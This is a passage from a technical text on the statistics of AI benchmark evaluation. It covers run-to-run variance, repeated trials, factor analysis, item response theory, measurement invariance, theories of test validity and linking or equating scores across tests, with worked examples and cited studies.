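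Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is close to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the accuracy of one of the models. For a score of 70% on 500 items, this rule of thumb gives about 105 changed marks. The two mathematics runs differed on 100 marks, about as many as two different models with similar scores usually would. This is only weak evidence that the system changed, because two runs of an unchanged model would also differ on about 100 marks if its variance within items were 0.10.

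### Why repeats are not extra items

Suppose the first team runs all 500 items five times and averages the results. It now has 2,500 marks, and it may be tempted to calculate the margin of error as if it had tested 2,500 items. But five replies to one question say nothing about other questions. With N items and R repeats, the variance of the average score is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/N

for generalized accuracy, and σ_w²/(NR) for benchmark accuracy. The table shows the 95% margins for the running example.

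| Calculation | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.1 points | ±1.0 | 0 |
| Generalized accuracy | ±4.0 points | ±3.5 | ±3.4 |
| Treating every reply as a new item | ±4.0 points | ±1.8 | 0 |

After five runs, the mistaken margin is about half the correct width for similar questions and almost twice the correct width for these same questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of the same size in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. Pooling all the replies gave margins that were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

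Pooling trials is an easy mistake to make. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) warns against it, but also gives a general formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of trials.

Even unlimited repeats can reduce the variance for generalized accuracy only by a factor of 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which is 1.4 in the running example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured a median factor of 1.34, so repeats could narrow the typical model's margin of error by at most 14%. About 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little random variation to average out. They used a temperature of 0.3, and the factor could be larger at the higher temperatures that many evaluators use.

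A team with a fixed budget should usually add items before adding trials per item if it wants its results to generalise beyond the items tested. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when the variance between items is five times the variance within them, four trials on each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of ten. But new items cost money to write and check, so the advantage shrinks when a good item costs far more than another trial.

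Wang, by contrast, recommends averaging over repeats, because Wang studies differences between models on the same items. Pairing the scores by item removes much of the variation in difficulty, so most of the remaining noise comes from the replies, and repeats reduce that noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If the evaluator also averages over many replies per question, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

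The comparison of the mathematics runs benefits even more, because if the system is unchanged, pᵢ is the same in both runs and item difficulty cancels out completely. Five runs under each team's setup would reduce the 3.0-point limit to about 1.4 points.

### How much real scores vary

Measurements from 2026 show that run-to-run variation differs greatly between tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point.

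Other tests are much less stable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of how well models use software tools, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. A language model grades that benchmark, so inconsistent grading probably accounts for part of the range. *When Elo Lies* (2026) used the Elo scale from chess to rate models on the problems from eight programming contests, and repeated the exercise three times.

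| Study | Test | Runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 | Larger Arabic benchmarks | 3 | Average standard deviation of 0.2 points or less |
| Jais 3 | AA-LCR-Ar, the least stable benchmark | 3 | Average standard deviation of 3.1 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 10 | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | LiveMCPBench | 23 | Range of 18.9 points |
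| When Elo Lies | Programming contests, Kimi K2 | 3 | Range of 29 Elo points |
| When Elo Lies | Programming contests, MiniMax-M2 | 3 | Range of 349 Elo points |

A range and a standard deviation can't be compared directly because the range tends to grow with more runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the range of 23 runs is, on average, nearly four standard deviations. LiveMCPBench's range therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about five points, and two runs could easily differ by ten points.

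The size of the test explains some of the variation, because luck averages out over more items, but not all of it. SWE-bench Verified has as many items as the mathematics test, yet two runs of an agent whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points would differ by up to 4.2 points 95% of the time. A four-point gap would therefore be normal there, even if it looks suspicious in a test of short answers.

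A team that uses another test's figure may therefore be badly wrong. Grynets and colleagues decline to publish model scores until repeated runs have established how much they vary. But a standard deviation calculated from three runs is very rough, with a 95% range for the true value from about half the estimate to about six times it. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

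Item-by-item scores give a much better estimate from the same number of runs, because each of the 500 items provides a small measurement of variation. Zhou, Wen and colleagues suggest that two or three runs are enough. They assume that random variation affects each item independently, so their method would miss anything that shifts a whole run, such as a temporary problem with the provider's service. Spreading the repeat runs over several days would help to reveal such shifts.

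A team should also report the variation itself, because a model can score higher on a ratio and still vary more between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a ratio called the *intraclass correlation*, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), which is 0.71 in the mathematics example. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, and they conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. But the variance within tasks works out at about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's score would move more from run to run. GPT-4o had little variance of any kind because it solved only 6.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5 solved 44.2%.

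### When every repeat shares the same choice

The limits calculated so far assume exact repeats, in which only the replies or the sample of items change. Buzbas and Devezer (2026) ask what happens when repeats are not exact. Their paper, *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, is about scientific experiments in general, and this section extends their argument to AI evaluation.

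Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model would reach the 65% pass mark, and each run gives a verdict of pass or fail. The chance of passing depends partly on the prompt template. Let φ be the chance with one particular template and μ the average over all reasonable templates. The amount of variation between templates is

ρ = Var(φ)/[μ(1 − μ)]

which is 0 if the template makes no difference.

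In what Buzbas and Devezer call the *benchmark model* (the name has nothing to do with AI benchmarks), all m runs share one value of φ. Here, that means the evaluator picks one template and uses it every time. The proportion of passes then estimates μ with a variance of

μ(1 − μ)[1/m + (m − 1)ρ/m]

The 1/m term comes from chance variation in individual runs and shrinks as the evaluator adds runs. The other term comes from the choice of template, which affects every run alike, so the variance never falls below μ(1 − μ)ρ no matter how many runs there are. With μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

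| Runs | Standard deviation if ρ = 0 | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 | Equivalent number of exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 21.8 points | 5.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 16.5 points | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 15.9 points | 9.9 |

A thousand runs with one template provide less information than ten exact repeats. Buzbas and Devezer compare this to reading one thermometer repeatedly. The average converges on that thermometer's typical reading, but more readings won't reveal that it runs hot.

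In the *operational model*, every replication has its own φ, as if 100 teams each wrote a template and ran it once. The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/m, so 100 runs give a standard deviation of 5 points whatever the value of ρ. But the verdicts can't be used to estimate ρ. Fifty passes in 100 runs could mean that every template has an even chance of passing, or that half the templates always pass and the other half always fail. The evaluator has to run some templates more than once to distinguish these cases. Ten templates with ten runs each would give a standard deviation of 6.9 points for ρ = 0.1 and would also show how much the templates differ.

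Buzbas and Devezer conclude that researchers can't reliably distinguish a result that replicates 80% of the time from one that replicates 20% of the time. With 50 replications and ρ = 0.15, the likely estimates run from 46% to 100% for the first result and from 0% to 54% for the second. But these figures come from the benchmark model, and Buzbas and Devezer accept that the operational model is closer to how scientists carry out replication projects. Under the operational model, researchers could easily distinguish the two results with 50 verdicts. Buzbas and Devezer reply that a researcher can't tell from verdicts alone which model applies.

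AI evaluators are better placed, because their records show whether the runs shared a template. They also have scores and item-by-item marks, which carry more information than verdicts. Yet their habits make the variance floor more relevant to them than to most scientists. Different laboratories unavoidably recruit different people, whereas evaluation teams often download the same harness, prompts and items. Close agreement between their scores may show only that they all used the same thermometer. (If the claim covers just one template, the target is φ and the floor disappears.)

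### What agreement between runs can show

Close agreement between several runs would show that the mathematics score is reliable, but it wouldn't show what the test measures. The same is true of the "reasoning" benchmark of short stories. In *Openness and Reproducibility*, Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a deliberately silly method that always estimates that half of ravens are black, whatever birds the researcher sees. Every laboratory that uses the method will get the same result, but that result will be true only by luck.

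A realistic example is two laboratories that share code with a mistake in it. AI evaluation has many such mistakes. When Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-use benchmarks, the experts found that 92 had been scored incorrectly. Some of the errors came from model graders and might change on a second attempt, but others came from fixed rules and incorrect answer keys, which will fail the same correct reply every time.

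Agreement is more informative when the runs have less in common. If the second team had written its own harness and also scored 70%, a bug in the first team's code would be an unlikely explanation, but both harnesses would still use the same questions and answers. New questions would guard against a faulty key or memorised answers. Even then, the scores might agree because both sets of questions reward careful reading more than mathematics. Gundersen distinguishes repeating an experiment from *corroborating* a theory, which requires a new prediction that could be wrong. One example is the earlier prediction that models with high scores on the stories would also do well on the logic puzzles, which can only be tested with scores from many models.

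## Using results from many models to see what tests share

Two tests of the same capability should put models in roughly the same order. Checking this takes results from many models. If a single model scores lower on the logic puzzles than on the story benchmark, the puzzles may just be harder.

Evaluators usually compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If no models tie,

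ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Say five models finish first to fifth on the stories, and on the puzzles the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have moved by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is less impressive than it looks. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and eight of these agree with the first order at least this closely, so two unrelated tests would reach 0.8 about one time in 15.

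### Agreement that comes from scale

Larger and newer language models generally do better on tests, which raises the correlation even between unrelated ones. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, though height is not a measure of vocabulary. Testing more models guards against chance correlations but doesn't solve this bigger problem.

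Suppose a logic test and a geography quiz correlate at 0.90 across a set of models, and each correlates at 0.94 with the models' scale, measured for instance by the number of parameters. A *partial correlation* removes what scale predicts from both sets of scores and correlates what is left:

(r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)) = (0.90 − 0.94²) / (1 − 0.94²) ≈ 0.14

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with scale. After the correction, a model that is better at logic than others of its size is only slightly more likely to be better at geography too. If each test had correlated at 0.60 with scale, the corrected correlation would have been 0.84.

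When scale predicts the scores this well, small changes in the correlations change the result a lot. With correlations of 0.93 instead of 0.94, the remainder would be 0.26, and with 0.95 it would be slightly negative. A small remainder also doesn't prove that the tests measure different things. If reasoning ability depends almost entirely on scale, removing the effect of scale also removes most of the differences in reasoning, and the evaluator needs a different set of models to learn more.

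Published correlations have the same problem. Epoch AI compared the benchmarks in its public database and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's methods note has these two figures reversed, but only this order fits its conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) So a mathematics test has only a little more in common with another mathematics test than with a test of something else.

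Some of these pairs have only five models in common. The range of release dates also matters. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so their order can differ more from test to test.

### How factor analysis works

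Twenty tests have 190 correlations between them, too many to interpret one by one. *Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for them. It describes each model's scores as

x = Lf + e

where x lists the model's scores on all the tests and f lists its standing on each factor. The numbers in L, called *loadings*, give the strength of the link between each test and each factor. The errors in e cover everything peculiar to one test, such as an odd answer format.

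The analyst starts by calculating the correlation between every pair of tests. She then decides how many factors to keep, often by generating random tables of the same size and keeping only the factors that explain more than random data would. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, perhaps these:

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 0.2 |
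| History | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Geography | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the analyst can calculate the expected correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For algebra and geometry, this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For algebra and history, it is 0.17. Finally, the analyst names the factors, here probably "mathematics" and "factual knowledge". The names are her interpretation, since the calculation produces only numbers.

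This analysis is *exploratory*, because every test can load on every factor. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the analyst fixes some loadings at zero in advance, such as a history test's loading on a mathematics factor, and checks whether the data still fit. This tests a theory more strictly, because the data may not fit those constraints.

Real results rarely divide so neatly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension describes the results of 39 benchmarks well. "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, is the main pattern left after removing that dimension. Psychologists found a similar general factor in human test scores and named it *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, rather than the number of abilities someone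 has. A model doing well at many things is therefore not in itself evidence of a general factor.

### Separating capability from size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the general factor in language models is largely a stand-in for size. Earlier studies had disagreed about the number of factors. One found three in the results of 29 models, and another found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance among 591 models. Kearns proposes the *structured capabilities model*, which adds size to the factor equation:

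f = w · log n + u  and  x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the model's number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each capability, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. The scores x′ are adjusted for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow, since no score can exceed 100%.

Kearns used results for 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement, but much of it remains. (The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because it leaves out how much data the developer used in training.)

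An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and reading tables, the second on sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third on keeping track of objects as they change hands. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size.

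The results only partly support this. When Kearns adjusted the scores for the S-shaped curve but left size out, the factors divided in almost the same way, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The adjustment, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still track size fairly closely. Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. The structured model did better than a rival method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Adding size gave a better balance between fit and complexity, so it is worth including even if it doesn't account for the general factor.

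### From test scores to single items

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. *Item response theory*, which testers developed for human examinations, starts from the mark on each item. In its common three-parameter form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and c is the chance of guessing the answer. The number a, called the *discrimination*, is higher when the item separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. For a four-option question with b = 0 and c = 0.25, the formula gives these chances:

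| Ability θ | Low discrimination (a = 1) | High discrimination (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 34% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 91% | More than 99% |

Software estimates these numbers by adjusting the values for every model and item to make the recorded marks as probable as it can. It can then predict marks that the analyst held back. To see whether two tests share one ability, the analyst can first give each model a single ability value, θ, for both tests, then a separate θ for each test, and compare the predictions. If using separate values predicts the held-back marks much better, the tests probably measure different things.

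The *multidimensional* version of the theory handles several abilities at once by replacing a(θ − b) with a sum over abilities, Σaₖ(θₖ − bₖ). A question about a contract might have high discrimination for both arithmetic and searching long text, whereas a plain arithmetic problem would have it only for arithmetic.

Another use is to detect when a model's answers stop fitting its estimated ability, for instance when it fails easy items and passes hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the theory to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. According to the project's summary, the method could detect when someone had changed a model "under the hood". The two mathematics teams could use the same idea to look for a pattern in the 100 marks that changed.

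### What BenchMIRT found inside benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows how item-level analysis can expose a misleading label. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten safety. Ai2 didn't give the software these labels, but the two main dimensions the software found matched them. The table gives some correlations between benchmark scores and the two dimensions.

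| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, and the safety scale seems to run backwards here, so −0.90 indicates a close link with safety.

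BBQ is the clearest case of a test that measures something other than its label. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have reasoned badly about what the sentence implies. WMDP counts a model as safer if it fails to supply dangerous knowledge, so a weak model gets a good score because it knows little.

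Some items in a benchmark can also test something different from the rest. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and Ai2 found that these items had much less to do with safety than the others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reached a similar result with 81 models. Assuming three related abilities (for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and copyright requests) predicted held-out scores better than assuming one. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that hasn't memorised the lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse.

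BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-back marks, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. But the dimensions it finds depend on which benchmarks are included, as Ai2 acknowledges. A suite of reasoning and safety tests produced a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, which doesn't show that reasoning is a single ability. Eight algebra tests and eight geometry tests might have split reasoning into separate dimensions. The models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

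### When a test changes meaning between models

All these methods combine results from different models, so they depend on measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the result, ξ is the ability or trait behind it, and g is the group. Once we know a model's ability, knowing its group should not help us predict its score any better. Weaker versions require only part of this, such as equal loadings across groups.

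An item shows *differential item functioning* when models of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose there are two families, each with ten models, and all the models are equally good at mathematics. Nine models in one family solve a word problem about cricket, but only four in the other do. The item probably depends on something besides mathematics, such as knowing the rules of cricket. The analyst has to match models on ability before comparing them, because one family could also have a higher average score by being better at mathematics.

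Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. They found differences between the developers on 13 of 398 items when they matched models on one overall ability to refuse, but on only one item when they matched them separately on each of three types of request. Mixing the types can create false differences. If one developer's models are unusually strict about song lyrics, their high totals will match them with models that are stricter about dangerous requests, and they will look lenient on those requests by comparison. However, the separate abilities are estimated from the same items being tested, so matching on them can also hide a real difference between developers.

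The same study compared open models with those that companies offer only as a service. Their average scores were 51% and 78%, but no item behaved differently between the two groups once the team matched the models on ability.

Questionnaires show larger differences. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models imitated particular people while answering a 44-item personality inventory. When the models had only demographic information about those people, 22 items had different loadings in DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. An average over the 44 answers would therefore mean somewhat different things in the two models. This result concerns imitated personality and may not carry over to tests of skill. A 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, described the search for such differences between model families as "still nascent".

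BBQ suggests how a test of skill or safety might measure something different as models improve. A low score may mostly reflect poor reasoning in weak models, but once models can do the reasoning that every question requires, any remaining failures are more likely to come from stereotypes. Two runs of one unchanged model avoid this problem, but an evaluator who compares a model with its successor can't assume that the test measures the same thing in both.

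### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

An evaluator can have all these statistics and still not know what it takes for a test to measure a capability. On the *causal* account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test measures mathematical reasoning if mathematical reasoning exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. On the *inferential* account, due to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the score, such as choosing a model to tutor schoolchildren. The *nomological* account, from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 work, defines a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test is valid if its scores show the expected relations.

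Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the nomological account suits current language models best. The causal account requires reasoning to exist inside the model. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition and the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. Freiesleben thinks that refusing to talk about models' capabilities at all would be too strict, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

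Freiesleben makes a different objection to the inferential account, that it helps an evaluator judge a conclusion but offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need support from a network of theoretical relations, so an evaluator can use the inferential and network accounts together.

Under Freiesleben's procedure, researchers draw up the network before writing any tests. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities and puts a general factor above them. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing number sequences and judging logical arguments. It should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a test for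 each task, confirm that independent tests of the same task agree, and combine the task scores into a weighted average.

The combined score can then be checked in two ways. The *convergent* check is whether reasoning scores correlate with scores for related abilities, such as working memory. The *discriminant* check is whether reasoning scores are unrelated to scores for abilities that are separate in the network, such as emotional intelligence. The convergent check isn't enough by itself, because a measure of model size would also correlate with working memory scores.

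### Convergent and discriminant checks on real benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind on 53 models, using 48 benchmarks after dropping eight for saturation or formatting problems. Capability tests with the same label generally agreed, so convergence was good. But reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with each other, so the tests discriminated poorly between the two capabilities.

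Scores on individual items led to the same conclusion. Giving each model two abilities instead of one improved the AUROC of the predictions by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, so the different labels gave no extra reason to separate the abilities. The improvement was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so these tests do distinguish the two behaviours.

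How similarly two tests rank models could depend more on whether they share a format than on whether they share a label. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which a model graded free replies. BBQ, a test of bias, also agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, which supports Ai2's finding from a separate analysis.

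These results don't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability in language models. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general dimension that runs through most benchmarks, which could hide smaller differences. However, they repeated the analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024 and got similar results.

### How far correlations can be trusted

Borsboom and colleagues object that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Two tests might agree because both depend on reasoning, because both reward long answers, or because the same web pages helped models with each. Freiesleben replies that if a common cause exists, correlations should be among its effects, so a lack of them counts against a test. If no such cause exists, agreement with the network still gives some reason to use the word "reasoning". This is a fair defence of a modest claim,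 but it doesn't justify predicting what will happen when a developer changes the format or the training data, because that depends on what causes the correlations.

Some useful measures don't need their parts to correlate. The Apgar score, which Desai and colleagues mention, sums up a newborn's condition from five signs. A safety score could likewise combine separate risks, and weak correlations between them would not make it a bad summary.

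Networks borrowed from human psychology may also fit language models poorly. Kearns describes a study in which sorting leaderboard results into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory didn't produce an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may turn out to be different, but wants to start with the human one so that "reasoning" keeps its ordinary meaning. Kearns prefers to build the network from the models' results.

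When the data conflict with the network, either the tests or the network could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. Researchers who always blamed the benchmarks could keep a mistaken network forever, so they should decide beforehand which results would make them revise it.

Another problem is that developers release the versions that did well in their own tests, and many models are modified copies of others. A thousand copies of one model provide little more evidence about how abilities go together than the original does. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) handles this by choosing 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all correlate below 0.8 with one another. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families of models when they calculated their margins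 of error. Both methods reduce the problem, but neither produces a random sample, and it is unclear what population such a sample would come from.

Using a small set of models can also make the statistical results unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional methods of fitting the formulas could be impractical for very large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread.

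If the second mathematics team writes 500 new problems, it can still learn something from a small set of models. It should run both sets of problems on models of similar size and age from several developers, along with an unrelated test in the same format, such as a history quiz. If scores on the two mathematics sets correlate much more closely with each other than with scores on the history quiz, scale and format are unlikely to fully explain the correlation. If scores on all three tests correlate equally well, the team has learned which models are generally stronger, but not whether its new problems test the same mathematics as the old ones.

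## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

Suppose the second mathematics team writes 500 new problems, and the old and new sets appear to test the same mathematics, based on many models' scores. The new problems may still be harder, so the team needs a rule for converting scores, such as treating 66% on the new set as equivalent to 70% on the old. Examination boards have strict conditions for treating converted scores as interchangeable.

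### When two scores are interchangeable

The US National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) uses *equating* only for different forms of a single test. The forms must follow one blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, and serve the same purposes under the same conditions. In 2000 the testing researchers Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five requirements for equating.

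| Requirement | What has to be true | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same attribute | Converting geography scores into mathematics scores, however well they correlate |
| Equal reliability | Both tests are equally precise | Treating a score on a 50-item quiz like one on a 500-item examination |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and then converting it back gives the original score | Using a prediction as a conversion |
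| Equity | No test-taker has a reason to prefer one test | A form that gives weak candidates a better chance of a lucky pass |
| Population invariance | The same conversion works for every group | A conversion that suits one developer's models and not another's |

Prediction fails the symmetry requirement because predicted scores move towards the average. Say two tests each have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores correlate at 0.8. A model with 80 on the first test has a predicted score of 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76 on the second. Predicting back from 76 gives 60 + 0.8 × 16 = 72.8 on the first test, not the original 80.

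Equity is hard to satisfy when two forms differ in reliability. If the pass mark is 65%, a model with a 60% chance of solving each item will pass a 500-item form about 1% of the time and a 50-item form about 24% of the time, so a developer who only wanted a pass would choose the short one. The psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in 1980 that real tests can satisfy equity exactly only if they are already parallel, and parallel tests don't need a conversion. In practice, testers try to satisfy it approximately.

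Population invariance is easier to measure. The studies in von Davier and Liu (2006), *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, use a formula from Dorans and Holland:

RMSD(x) = √(Σ wⱼ[eⱼ(x) − e(x)]²) / σ

Here e(x) is the score that x converts to when the conversion is based on the whole population's data, and eⱼ(x) is the score it converts to when the conversion is based on group j's data. The weight wⱼ reflects group j's size, and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the second test. Suppose a score of 70 on the old problems converts to 66 based on data from all models together, but to 68 based on one developer's models and 64 based on another's. With equal weights and σ = 10, the result is 0.2 standard deviations.

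In North Carolina, researchers linked a state mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of pupils' attainment. The link predicted statewide results well, but it needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which were large enough to make it unsuitable for individual pupils. An evaluator who converts one model's score faces the same problem as someone converting one pupil's.

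### Weaker links

Tests that fail some of these requirements can still have a useful connection. The National Research Council describes three weaker kinds.

*Calibration* puts tests on one scale when they cover the same framework but differ in length, difficulty or reliability. A team could calibrate a 50-item version of the mathematics test to the full one, though the converted scores would keep the short test's larger margin of error. *Projection* predicts scores on one test from scores on another and does not assume that they measure the same thing. An evaluator could project coding scores from mathematics scores, but would need a separate projection for the reverse. *Moderation*, the weakest kind of link, matches scores on different tests taken by different groups. An evaluator might treat the top tenth on each test as equal, or ask judges which scores deserve the same grade, but the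 results support only very general comparisons.

Virginia changed its school tests in 1997 and linked the new ones to the old. In a representative sample of 596 pupils, scores on the two mathematics tests for 13- and 14-year-olds correlated at 0.81. The Council considers this high but still a sign of substantive differences between the tests. The link closely predicted results for the state as a whole, but individual districts varied substantially.

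### A conversion through shared items

The simplest way to collect data for a link is to give both tests to the same test-takers. Pupils who take both get tired, or learn something from the first test that helps with the second. A language model that starts each item afresh has neither problem, so this design suits AI evaluation. But companies withdraw old models, and then nobody can run them on a new test.

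The usual alternative is an *anchor test*, a set of items that both groups take. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists this as the "nonequivalent groups with anchor test" design. In the invented example below, older models took the old problems, newer models took the new ones, and both groups took 50 shared items.

| Group | Its own test: mean | Its own test: standard deviation | Shared items: mean | Shared items: standard deviation |
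|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, old problems | 60% | 10 points | 55% | 10 points |
| Newer models, new problems | 66% | 12 points | 65% | 10 points |

Linear equating matches scores that are equally many standard deviations from the mean. The team first uses the older models to convert an old score x into a shared-item score v, then uses the newer models to convert v into a new score y:

v = 55 + (10/10)(x − 60) = x − 5

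y = 66 + (12/10)(v − 65) = 1.2v − 12

Combining the two gives y = 1.2x − 18. An old score of 70% corresponds to 1.2 × 70 − 18 = 66% on the new problems, so a model that scored 70% and then 66% would not have declined.

Now suppose the answers to ten of the 50 shared items leaked into the newer models' training data. These models get all ten right and still average 65% on the other 40, so their mean on the shared items rises to 72%. The standard deviation shrinks to about 8 points, because every model now gets the same ten marks. The second equation becomes

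y = 66 + (12/8)(v − 72) = 1.5v − 42

and the whole conversion becomes y = 1.5x − 49.5.

| Score on the new problems | Old score it is worth, with no leak | Old score it appears to be worth after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 60% | 69% |
| 66% | 70% | 77% |
| 78% | 80% | 85% |

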